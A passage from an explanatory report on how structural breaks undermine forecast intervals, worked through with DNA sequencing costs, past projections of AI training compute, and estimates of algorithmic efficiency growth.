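A later break reduces coverage less. With known parameters and δ = K, coverage at nine periods is 62% if the break starts four periods after the forecast and 83% if it starts six periods after.

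How serious it is for progress to slow by half depends on the technology. Transistor costs have a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 in Farmer and Lafond's data, so halving the rate of progress is a break of about one volatility. For solar modules, the same proportional slowdown is only a third of the volatility. If the parameters are known, the bias reaches the edge of the interval, and coverage falls to about half, at

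τ = (1.96K/δ)²

This gives 3.5 years for transistors and about 35 years for solar modules. Technologies that improve quickly and smoothly have the narrowest intervals relative to their progress, so they leave the interval soonest after a change of pace.

### A break inside the estimation window

Now suppose the break happened k periods before the forecast. Of the m changes in the window, the last k have the new drift and the other m − k have the old one. The average moves only part of the way to the new drift, and it remains off by

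δ(1 − k/m)

Two years after a break, a ten-year average reflects a fifth of the change in drift, so the forecast error has a bias of τ times the remaining four fifths.

The break also affects the width. The two groups of changes have different averages, and the usual formula counts the distance between them as if it were random scatter. On average, the estimated variance becomes

K² + δ² · k(m − k) / (m(m − 1))

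The extra term is largest, at slightly more than δ²/4, when the break is in the middle of the window. A break of three volatilities halfway through ten changes multiplies the estimated variance by 3.5, which makes the interval nearly twice as wide as it should be.

Whether coverage ends up too low or too high depends on which effect is larger. These are approximate coverages of the full 95% interval with ten changes and a break of δ = 3K:

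| Years since the break | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2 | 86% | 25% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 75% |
| 8 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Two years after the break, the drift estimate is still badly wrong, and coverage is far too low at all but the shortest horizons. After eight years, the estimate has mostly adjusted to the new trend, but data from before the break still inflate the variance, so the interval is too wide. The intervals are equally wide on average at both times, so the difference in coverage comes entirely from the error in the drift estimate, which is four times as large at two years.

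In the row for five years, the intervals contain the outcome too often one year ahead and too rarely ten years ahead. A forecaster who checks the method only on one-year-ahead forecasts would conclude that it is too cautious, and might narrow intervals that are already too narrow at long horizons.

For very large breaks, the bias and the width both grow in proportion to δ, so the size of the break no longer affects whether the interval covers the outcome. With ten changes, the interval then covers the outcome up to about three years ahead if the break was three years ago, six years ahead if it was four years ago, and 13 years ahead if it was five years ago. If the break was seven or more years ago, the interval covers the outcome at every horizon.

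### Jumps in level and changes in volatility

If the series jumps by J just after the forecast, the bias stays at J while the interval keeps widening, so coverage recovers at longer horizons. With known parameters and a jump of 3K, a 95% interval has 15% coverage at one period, 83% at nine and 91% at 25. After a break in drift, coverage instead falls as the horizon lengthens.

A past jump raises coverage. One jump of size J among m changes raises the estimated variance by J²/m and shifts the estimated drift by J/m in the direction of the jump. The extra width always more than makes up for the error in the drift. After a jump of 5K somewhere in a ten-change window, the 95% interval covers the outcome more than 99% of the time at horizons from one to ten years.

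Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, found the same pattern in a simulation. They compared five classical methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on many time series and released in August 2026. One of their nine artificial processes has a slowly wandering level, temporary noise around it, and, 70% of the way through the data, a jump of ten times the noise's standard deviation. They generated 200 such series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, and forecast the next 12 steps. The classical methods' nominal 80% intervals covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide.

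Ebrahim and El-Kotory attribute the excess coverage to the jump inflating the estimated variance. This fits the formula for their shortest series, where one such jump among 23 changes roughly triples the variance of the changes. In their longest series, with 199 changes, the jump adds only about a quarter to the variance, which would raise the coverage of an 80% interval to about 85%, so something else must have widened those intervals. After fitting a jump that really was permanent, the classical methods may have treated the temporary noise as permanent too, and permanent shocks accumulate over the horizon. The study's nine processes do not include the same series without the jump, so it does not separate these causes.

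Ebrahim and El-Kotory deliberately placed the jump before the forecast period. They point out that no method can forecast a break in the test period, and they wanted to see whether each method would adapt to the new level. Their result is therefore not evidence that classical intervals are generally conservative about breaks. The same methods would have missed if the jump had come during the forecast period.

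A change in volatility makes the interval's width wrong but leaves the forecast centred. If the volatility doubles at the forecast date, a 95% interval covers 67% of outcomes at every horizon. If it halves, the interval covers practically all of them. If the volatility doubled halfway through the estimation window, the estimate mixes quiet and turbulent years, and coverage, leaving aside estimation error, is about 88%.

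### The cost of sequencing a genome

The cost of DNA sequencing shows how large a break can be. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked this cost at the sequencing centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) shows that the cost per human genome fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007.

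Taking the September or October figure from each year gives six annual changes, ranging from −0.28 to −0.77 on the log scale. The average drift is −0.43, a fall of about 35% a year, and the volatility is 0.18. A forecaster using these data in October 2007 would have had a short series but no obvious sign that the trend was about to break.

For October 2011, four years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 4 + 16/6, or 6.67. Its square root is 2.58, which gives a standard error of 0.47. With six changes, the t distribution has five degrees of freedom and its 95% point is 2.57, so the interval extends 1.20 in natural logs either side of the central forecast, which is a factor of 3.3. The central forecast is $1.27 million, and the 95% interval runs from $0.38 million to $4.2 million.

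The actual cost in October 2011 was $7,743, about a fiftieth of the interval's lower limit. The cost had already fallen below the interval within a year. The interval for October 2008 ran from $2.8 million to $7.7 million, but the actual cost was $342,502.

NHGRI dates the change to January 2008, when its centres moved from Sanger sequencing, the older chemical method, to "second-generation" machines. Over the next four years, the log cost fell by an average of 1.71 a year, equivalent to a fall in cost of about 82% a year. The drift therefore changed by −1.28 a year, about seven times the volatility. The correction for correlated shocks can at most double the variance, and even that would have left the cost at a thirtieth of the forecast interval's lower limit.

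Part of the drop reflects how NHGRI calculates the cost. It multiplies the cost of raw sequence by the amount needed for one genome, which changed with the technology. Sanger sequencing needed to read each part of the genome six times on average, while the new machines with the shortest reads needed 30 times. This raised the calculated cost per genome, so the price of raw sequence fell even faster than that cost did. But the figures since 2008 assume that a reference genome exists to guide the assembly, and without one the centres would need still more sequence. These factors don't come close to explaining why the outcome was 164 times lower than the central forecast.

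Repeating the calculation in October 2011 shows the opposite problem. The latest six changes now include two from before the break and four from after it, and the estimated volatility rises from 0.18 to 1.02. The inflation formula accounts for less than half of this increase in variance. Most of the rest comes from the years after the break, when the log cost fell by 3.04, 1.58, 0.88 and 1.32. The 95% interval for October 2015 runs from 6 cents to $44,000 per genome, which would almost certainly contain the outcome but is too wide to help anyone plan a sequencing project.

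The drift Farmer and Lafond report for DNA sequencing is about twice the rate before 2008, so their series evidently includes the break, and much of the volatility they measure comes from a change in the process. DNA sequencing is also the fastest-improving and most volatile of their technologies, so this one break may account for part of the close relation they found between drift and volatility. The break has little effect on their overall hindcast results, because the 13-point series supplies only 28 of the 6,391 forecasts.

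### Why changes of mean cause the largest failures

Economists have studied the same problem in forecasts of output, inflation and unemployment. They call it "forecast failure" when a forecast does significantly worse than expected from its past performance. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, conclude that location shifts "are the key culprit" in such failures. A location shift is a change in the average value around which the modelled quantity varies. In the drift model, that quantity is the annual change and its average is the drift, so a break in drift is a location shift.

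They reach this conclusion by listing the possible sources of forecast error and checking whether each averages to zero. The error from a shift in an intercept or a long-run growth rate does not, because the shift moves every future outcome in the same direction while the forecast stays the same. Other changes may only increase the spread of the errors.

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, give a simple version of the algebra. Suppose the outcome is a constant plus the effects of several explanatory variables, each measured as a deviation from its own mean:

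y = θ₀ + Σ βᵢ(zᵢ − κᵢ) + shock

Here θ₀ is the mean of y (unrelated to the θ for correlated shocks), zᵢ is an explanatory variable, κᵢ is its mean and βᵢ is the strength of its effect. If θ₀ shifts to a new value, every forecast is off by the difference until the forecaster revises θ₀. If the effects βᵢ change instead, the forecasts become less accurate but remain right on average, because the deviations of zᵢ from κᵢ still average to zero. Forecasts also remain right on average if the model leaves out a relevant variable, as long as that variable's mean does not change.

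Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, proved a related result for models that predict a series from its own past values. If the long-run mean of the series stays the same, the forecast errors average to zero over all possible histories, even if the dependence on past values or the variance of the shocks changes.

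A change in drift matters most for technology forecasts because the coverage of a 95% interval then keeps falling as the horizon grows. With known parameters, correlated shocks can lower coverage only to about 83%, and a doubling of volatility only to 67%, however long the horizon.

A location shift also causes repeated misses in the same direction. Castle and colleagues show that many standard economic models keep predicting a return to the old equilibrium however far the data have moved from it. A forecast that extends a fixed trend line has the same fault. The random-walk forecast reduces this problem by restarting from the latest observation, but it still misses on the same side until the window has moved past the break.

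Some proponents of the claim that location shifts are the main cause of forecast failure qualify it themselves. Clements and Hendry acknowledge that whether a break has occurred depends partly on the model. If a model includes a term that switches on at the right date, its parameters stay constant throughout, so the same event can be a break for one model and not for another. For example, a model of sequencing costs that included the arrival of second-generation machines, with the right date and effect, would have had no break in 2008. Castle and colleagues accept that only a misspecified model can fail in this way, so a failure can be due both to a location shift and to something the model left out.

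Misspecification can also make the intervals unreliable when there is no break. Castle and colleagues cite Corsi, Pollock and Prakken, who found that positive correlation between a model's errors can make its standard errors too small, so that forecasts appear to fail too often. Castle and colleagues expect a careful economist to remove the correlation by adding more past values to the model. Technology series are usually too short for that, so location shifts may well explain the most extreme forecast misses but not the routine ones.

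According to Castle and colleagues, an error in the latest data point has much the same effect as a location shift. If the latest cost is recorded as 10% too high, the drift model's whole forecast rises by about 10%. The trend also tilts slightly, because the drift estimate uses the same point.

Bias is also not always the largest part of the error. Pesaran and Timmermann's *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006) showed that keeping data from before a break can be best, because the data may add less error through bias than they remove through greater precision. Nocciola's *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* extended this result to models of several series that move together in the long run.

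Under the drift model, when two of ten changes come from after the break, averaging all ten gives a smaller expected squared error than averaging the latest two unless the break exceeds about 0.8K. But with a break of that size, the interval based on all ten changes has only about 78% coverage at ten years. Using only the latest two restores 95% coverage if no further break occurs, but makes the interval more than seven times as wide on the log scale.

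## How have forecasts of AI training compute fared when its growth rate changed?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Its growth rate has changed sharply at least once, and some extrapolations are old enough to check against later models. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported a trend that, if extended to early 2022, overshoots the largest models of that time by a factor of several thousand. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, published a projection that allowed for a slowdown. The largest known model of 2025 used more compute than the top of the projected range.

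### One clear break and one disputed break

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and early 2022. Where a paper did not state its training compute, they estimated it by counting the operations in the model's design or from the number of chips and the training time. They counted only the final training run, not earlier experiments.

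Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then spread through the field, and compute began to double about every 6 months. The drift in the natural log of compute rose from 0.42 to 1.39 a year, which means annual growth went from about 1.5-fold to 4-fold. A forecast that extended the old trend from 2010 to 2022 would have been too low by a factor of about 100,000.

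The exact date of this break has little effect on the estimated growth rate after it. Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 5.6 months when they started the new era in 2010 and 5.7 months when they started it in 2012. The earlier rate is less certain because the estimate uses 19 models spread over 58 years.

Sevilla and colleagues proposed a second change around 2015–2016, when some companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the same date, starting with AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go. They fitted a separate trend to these large models, with a doubling time of about 10 months, while the rest continued to double about every 6 months. But the large-model trend rests on only 16 systems, and the 95% interval for its doubling time is 7.7 to 17.1 months. They first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold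 to match. Other thresholds changed the doubling time only slightly, but the researchers remained unsure that the large models were a separate category.

Their data also fit a single trend that slowed a little around the end of 2017, when the doubling time for all models rose from 3.7 to 4.5 months. They preferred separate trends partly because some companies had suddenly spent much more. They cite estimates that training AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, cost $35 million in 2017, while training the language model GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020.

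The two trends could not both have lasted. If the large models used 100 times as much compute as ordinary models in late 2015 and their compute doubled every 10 months, ordinary models, doubling every 6 months, would have caught up by early 2024. If the initial gap was 1,000-fold, they would have caught up in 2028.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It looked for breaks among all notable models, among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when released, and among the ten largest language models. The results depend heavily on which of these groups is used.

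| Models included | Estimated break | Growth per year after the break |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | No break clearly improves the fit | 4.1-fold for 2010–2024 |
| Top ten, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3-fold |
| Top ten, without those two | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2-fold |
| Top ten, without those two, also allowing a jump in level | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8-fold |
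| Top ten language models | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) | 5.0-fold |

Including two Go-playing systems lowers the estimated recent growth rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Over five years, forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of more than three. Epoch AI left the systems out of its preferred estimate because, unlike most modern AI models, they used most of their compute to simulate games. This choice is reasonable, but a forecaster in 2018 would have had to make it without data on later systems.

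### OpenAI's 2018 trend

*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of OpenAI's 2018 analysis, covers the period from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems in the data for this trend.

OpenAI put AlexNet at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 300,000 times as much. The values below extend the trend from AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017. The figures for actual compute are estimates by Sevilla and colleagues for February 2022 and by Epoch AI for the other dates.

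| Date | Trend continued (FLOP) | Largest known models (FLOP) | Trend too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 280 |
| February 2022 | 6 × 10^27 | about 10^24 | 6,000 |
| March 2023 | 8 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 4,000 |

The growth rate accounts for only part of the error. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) concluded that analyses based on OpenAI's trend had overstated the growth rate by about a factor of two, because the doubling time was closer to 6 months. But a 6-month doubling time from the same starting point, AlphaGo Zero, gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP for February 2022, which is still 60 times too high. AlphaGo Zero had used an exceptional amount of compute for its date, and GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much almost three years later.

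AlphaGo Zero was the last point in the series, so it raised both the starting level and the slope of the extended trend. A few very expensive projects can similarly dominate a trend fitted to record-setting models, which is why Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting one.

The full 95% interval would have had to reach a factor of 6,000 to cover this outcome. The period from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero spans about five annual changes, and the forecast for February 2022 was 4.3 years ahead. With those numbers, the interval is that wide only if the volatility is at least 1.1 a year. The volatility of DNA sequencing, the highest in Farmer and Lafond's data, would have given a factor of only about 700.

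OpenAI gave no interval and made no forecast for 2022. It wrote that the trend might continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. The large error is therefore attributable to anyone who extended the trend line, since OpenAI's own statement was too vague to be that wrong.

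In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) doubted that the trend would last. According to Epoch AI's later summary, Carey argued that spending on training can't outgrow the economy by a wide margin for many years. This correctly implied that growth would slow, but not when or to what rate.

Extrapolating the slowdown would have caused the opposite error. Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov, who found in 2021 that the compute used in the largest training runs had taken more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. Extending even a two-year doubling time from GPT-3 would have given a forecast of 8 × 10^23 FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 used about 26 times as much. Lyzhov was describing the recent past, not forecasting, but the example shows how much a trend measured over a short window can depend on the model at either end.

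### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

Epoch AI's projection of 2022 was an attempt to allow for a future break explicitly. It assumed that growth would eventually return from the rapid pace of the deep-learning era to the slower pace of Moore's law, at an uncertain "reversion date". Compute follows

C(t) = C(0) · e^(gt)

where the growth rate g is a weighted geometric mean of the fast rate and the slow one:

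g = g_fast^w · g_slow^(1−w)

The weight w equals 1 in 2022, when growth is entirely at the fast rate, and falls smoothly towards 0:

w(t) = exp[−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²)]

Here R is the reversion date. Epoch AI states that the weight is one half at R, but the printed formula gives 0.61. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, a weight of 0.61 makes the doubling time at R about 9.6 months instead of 11, a small difference.

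To choose R, Epoch AI updated Carey's analysis and described three scenarios for how long fast growth could last. The scenarios differ in how quickly computation becomes cheaper and how much specialised chips help.

| Scenario | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
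| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

Each scenario is a distribution of dates around the figure in the table, and the weights are Epoch AI's best guesses. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths. For each path, it drew a random sample of the models since 2010, with repeats allowed, and fitted a growth rate to get the fast rate. It did the same with the older models to get a slow rate, averaged that with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, and then drew a reversion date.

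The central projection for the largest model in 2025 was about 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of about 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI does not state a probability for this range, but it gives 95% intervals for other results from the same simulation.

The range extends a factor of 3.7 below the central projection but only 1.7 above it. This is probably because an early reversion date could make a path much lower, while no path could grow faster than its fitted fast rate.

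### Was the 2025 outcome outside the range?

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites the same estimate for the largest model at the time. This estimate is about 6 times the central projection and 3.6 times the upper end of the range.

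The two figures measure broadly the same thing, because the projection was for the largest model and used a data set that counts the compute of the final training run. But the factor of 3.6 is only approximate.

Epoch AI did not specify a date within 2025 for its projection, and the result depends on the date. At the start of the year, the largest model with a published estimate was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well inside the projected range. In February xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the projection was for the start of the year, its upper end would rise to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by July at the projected growth rate, and Grok 4 exceeded that by a factor of only 1.7. On the same assumption, Grok-3 exceeded the upper end for February by a factor of 2.7.

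The compute estimates themselves contain errors. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of theirs to be accurate within a factor of about two. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on public statements from xAI, which it describes as often vague, and on an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up from Grok-3. Errors in the estimates alone could therefore explain the miss if the projection was for January, but probably not if it was for the middle of the year.

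The sign of the error can even depend on which AI model is compared with the projection. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that the models with the most compute were not always the best performers. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the central projection. Grok 4 is the right comparison because the projection was for the largest model, but the projection would have been slightly too high as a forecast of the compute behind the best models.

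Epoch AI also called its results "projections, not predictions". It asked what historical trends would imply if naively extended, and did not offer an overall best guess. A miss is therefore weak evidence about Epoch AI's judgement, but it does show what the method left out.

### Why allowing for a slowdown did not help

The simulation varied the growth rates and the reversion date but added no yearly shocks, so each simulated path was a smooth curve. Like a band drawn from the confidence interval for a slope, the range therefore allowed for error in the growth rate but not for accumulated shocks.

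The fitted slopes may also have varied too little between simulations. Drawing models at random treats each as independent evidence, although several models in a row can lie above or below the trend because their developers had similar hardware and budgets. Clements and Hendry showed that a line fitted to a random walk looks much more certain than it is.

If Epoch AI had added independent shocks with a volatility of about 0.5 to each of the three years, the upper end of its range would have risen to roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to reach the estimate for Grok 4. The lower end would have fallen to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, making the top of the range more than 50 times the bottom, instead of 6 or 7 times. A volatility of 0.5 is moderate, and it is smaller relative to the drift than the volatility of transistor costs.

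The assumed slowdown hardly lowered the central projection for 2025. If growth reverts after 8 years, the weight on the fast rate is still 0.93 in 2025, and projected compute is only about 12% lower than with no slowdown. The more important limitation was that the simulation allowed growth to slow but not to speed up. Training compute for the largest models then grew faster than projected, although another slowdown had been a natural concern after OpenAI's trend proved much too fast.

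It is hard to tell whether the faster growth in training compute after early 2022 was a structural break. Compute in the largest runs grew about sixfold a year from about 10^24 FLOP in early 2022 to Grok 4. But from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4, it grew an average of 4.3-fold a year, almost the same as the 4-fold rate for 2010–2022. The drift may have risen, or the record in early 2022 may have been temporarily low. A forecaster whose model includes shocks does not need to decide between these explanations in advance.

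In a more encouraging check, Epoch AI's 2024 update extrapolated from GPT-3 at a growth rate of 4-fold a year, which gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated the actual values at 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. But it had chosen the 4-fold rate using data that included both models, so this was not a true hindcast. Data from before GPT-3 give a rate of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the top ten. Those rates imply between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The range contains Epoch AI's estimate, but it comes from the difference between two data sets and has no stated probability.

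### What could change the growth rate now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year covers only past growth.

The most recent data are also incomplete. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known. If training compute had grown 5-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 10^27 FLOP by December 2025 and 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained larger models without publishing enough information to estimate their compute.

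Developers can also choose to use their compute elsewhere. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because at the time OpenAI could gain more from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI thought compute growth would probably return to its earlier trend. It also said that training compute is becoming harder to define. For example, when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

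Spending is the oldest reason to expect growth in training compute to slow. *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $260 billion in 2030. According to Epoch AI, total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. Epoch AI nevertheless says current trends appear set to continue through 2030.

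The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. If training compute grows twice as fast as the supply of new chips, the largest runs must take a larger share of that supply each year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their share can still rise. But a share that starts at 25% and doubles every year reaches 100% in two years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as total supply.

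Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If a third of present growth on the log scale disappeared and nothing replaced it, the rate would fall from 5-fold to about 2.9-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, either in larger clusters or across several sites.

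Power and construction times limit how quickly training compute can grow. The largest AI data centres use nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million US homes, and take about two years to build. These delays also make capacity easier to foresee than most influences on the trend. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have room for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 5 × 10^27 FLOP a month. If training compute grew 5-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run by then would need 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP and occupy the whole site for more than five months. The trend therefore looks physically possible until then, but it leaves little spare capacity at a single site.

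Developers may also stop training deliberately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training, announced in August 2026. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Both pauses followed safety incidents. Epoch AI's growth figures do not measure any effect of either pause.

Under the drift model, the effect of a pause in training would depend on what happens afterwards. If a two-week pause delays every later model by two weeks and growth then resumes at 5-fold a year, compute at any later date is about 6% lower than it would have been, a shift in level well within the error of the estimates. Regular pauses would change the drift. If growth stopped for three months of every year, the annual rate would fall from 5-fold to about 3.3-fold. A pause could have almost no lasting effect if developers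 kept installing chips in the meantime and used them for a larger run when training resumed.

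## How do breaks in algorithmic progress enter the forecast?

As methods and training data improve, developers get more capability from the same training compute. Forecasters therefore multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, the amount of compute that a base year's methods would have needed for the same result. A break in algorithmic progress changes the drift of effective compute just as a break in compute growth does, but it is harder to detect because researchers can estimate compute from chips and training time but have to infer efficiency by comparing models.

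### Inferring efficiency from performance

If a 2022 model performs as well as a 2020 model with a ninth of the compute, efficiency tripled each year on average. Such pairs are rare, so researchers usually fit statistical models to many systems at once.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and its amount of training data, and lets the effective amounts of both grow exponentially with the publication date. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

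Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model and related it to training compute C:

score = k · ln C + b

Here k is the gain in score per unit increase in ln C, where C is compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Raising b by 0.297 has the same effect as raising ln C by 0.297/0.168, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year. The intervals for the three families run from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, since Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold growth and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold.

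The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the successive models that reached that level with the least compute. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can train on the first model's outputs. A forecast for the most capable models should therefore not use the catch-up rate as its drift.

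Experiments give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the savings to larger models. They could account for growth of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar figure of 3.2-fold, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

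Anson Ho, a co-author of both statistical studies, gave his best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). The guess includes post-training, and he warned that it might change from day to day.

| Source | Basis | Growth in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | text-prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
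| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | prices of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined benchmark score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (95% intervals of three families) |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| MIRI | cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |

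Over five years, forecasts based on 3-fold and 60-fold annual growth differ by a factor of about three million. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, but the statistical estimates may also be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose how much compute to use based on how good their algorithms are. Estimates of progress are too low if developers with better algorithms use more compute, because some of the gain from algorithms is attributed to compute, and too high if they use less. According to Epoch AI, the growth rate in the 2024 study could be too high by as much as a factor of nine.

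### Measurement error and real variation

The ranges in the table describe uncertainty about an average rate of progress. A range of 1 to 50 does not mean that efficiency stood still in one year and grew 50-fold in another. Most of these studies fit one constant rate, so they estimate the drift but not the volatility.

Comparing models over short periods can make progress look extremely volatile. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues (2025) note that annualizing this difference would give a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold per year. The gap probably reflects differences between the two developers more than a month of progress.

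Suppose efficiency follows a random walk with drift on the log scale, and each yearly measurement has an independent error e(t) with standard deviation s. The measured change in one year is

µ + n(t) + e(t) − e(t−1)

and its variance is K² + 2s². Over τ years the intermediate errors cancel, leaving only the first and the last, so the variance of the measured change is

K²τ + 2s²

If a forecaster instead multiplies the variance of yearly changes by τ, the result is K²τ + 2s²τ. This treats measurement errors as permanent shocks that accumulate, so the interval is too wide.

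An unmodelled change in drift, by contrast, makes the usual interval too narrow. If the drift changes just after the forecast by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation D, it adds D²τ² to the variance of the outcome at horizon τ.

Each of the two mistakes can make the other harder to detect. The table uses K = 0.2, s = 0.5 and D = 0.3. With this value of D, a typical change in drift would turn 3-fold annual growth into 4-fold or 2.2-fold growth. The table assumes that the forecaster knows the old drift and the variance of the yearly changes, and it lists how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true value.

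| Years ahead | Measurement error, constant drift | Exact data, drift changes | Measurement error, drift changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 72% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 42% | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 31% | 86% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 23% | 71% |

In the last column, the coverage is exactly right at five years only because the two errors happen to be equal there. Better measurements would narrow the interval and worsen its coverage unless the forecaster also allowed for a change in drift.

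With a long enough series, a forecaster could separate the volatility of yearly changes, K, from the measurement error, s, by comparing changes over different periods. The variance of h-year changes is K²h + 2s², so its slope against h gives K² and its intercept gives 2s². Measurement error also makes successive changes negatively correlated, because an overestimate this year raises this year's change and lowers the next. Farmer and Lafond mostly found positive correlation between successive changes in technology costs. Without a reliable yearly series for algorithmic efficiency, forecasters have to assume a value for K.

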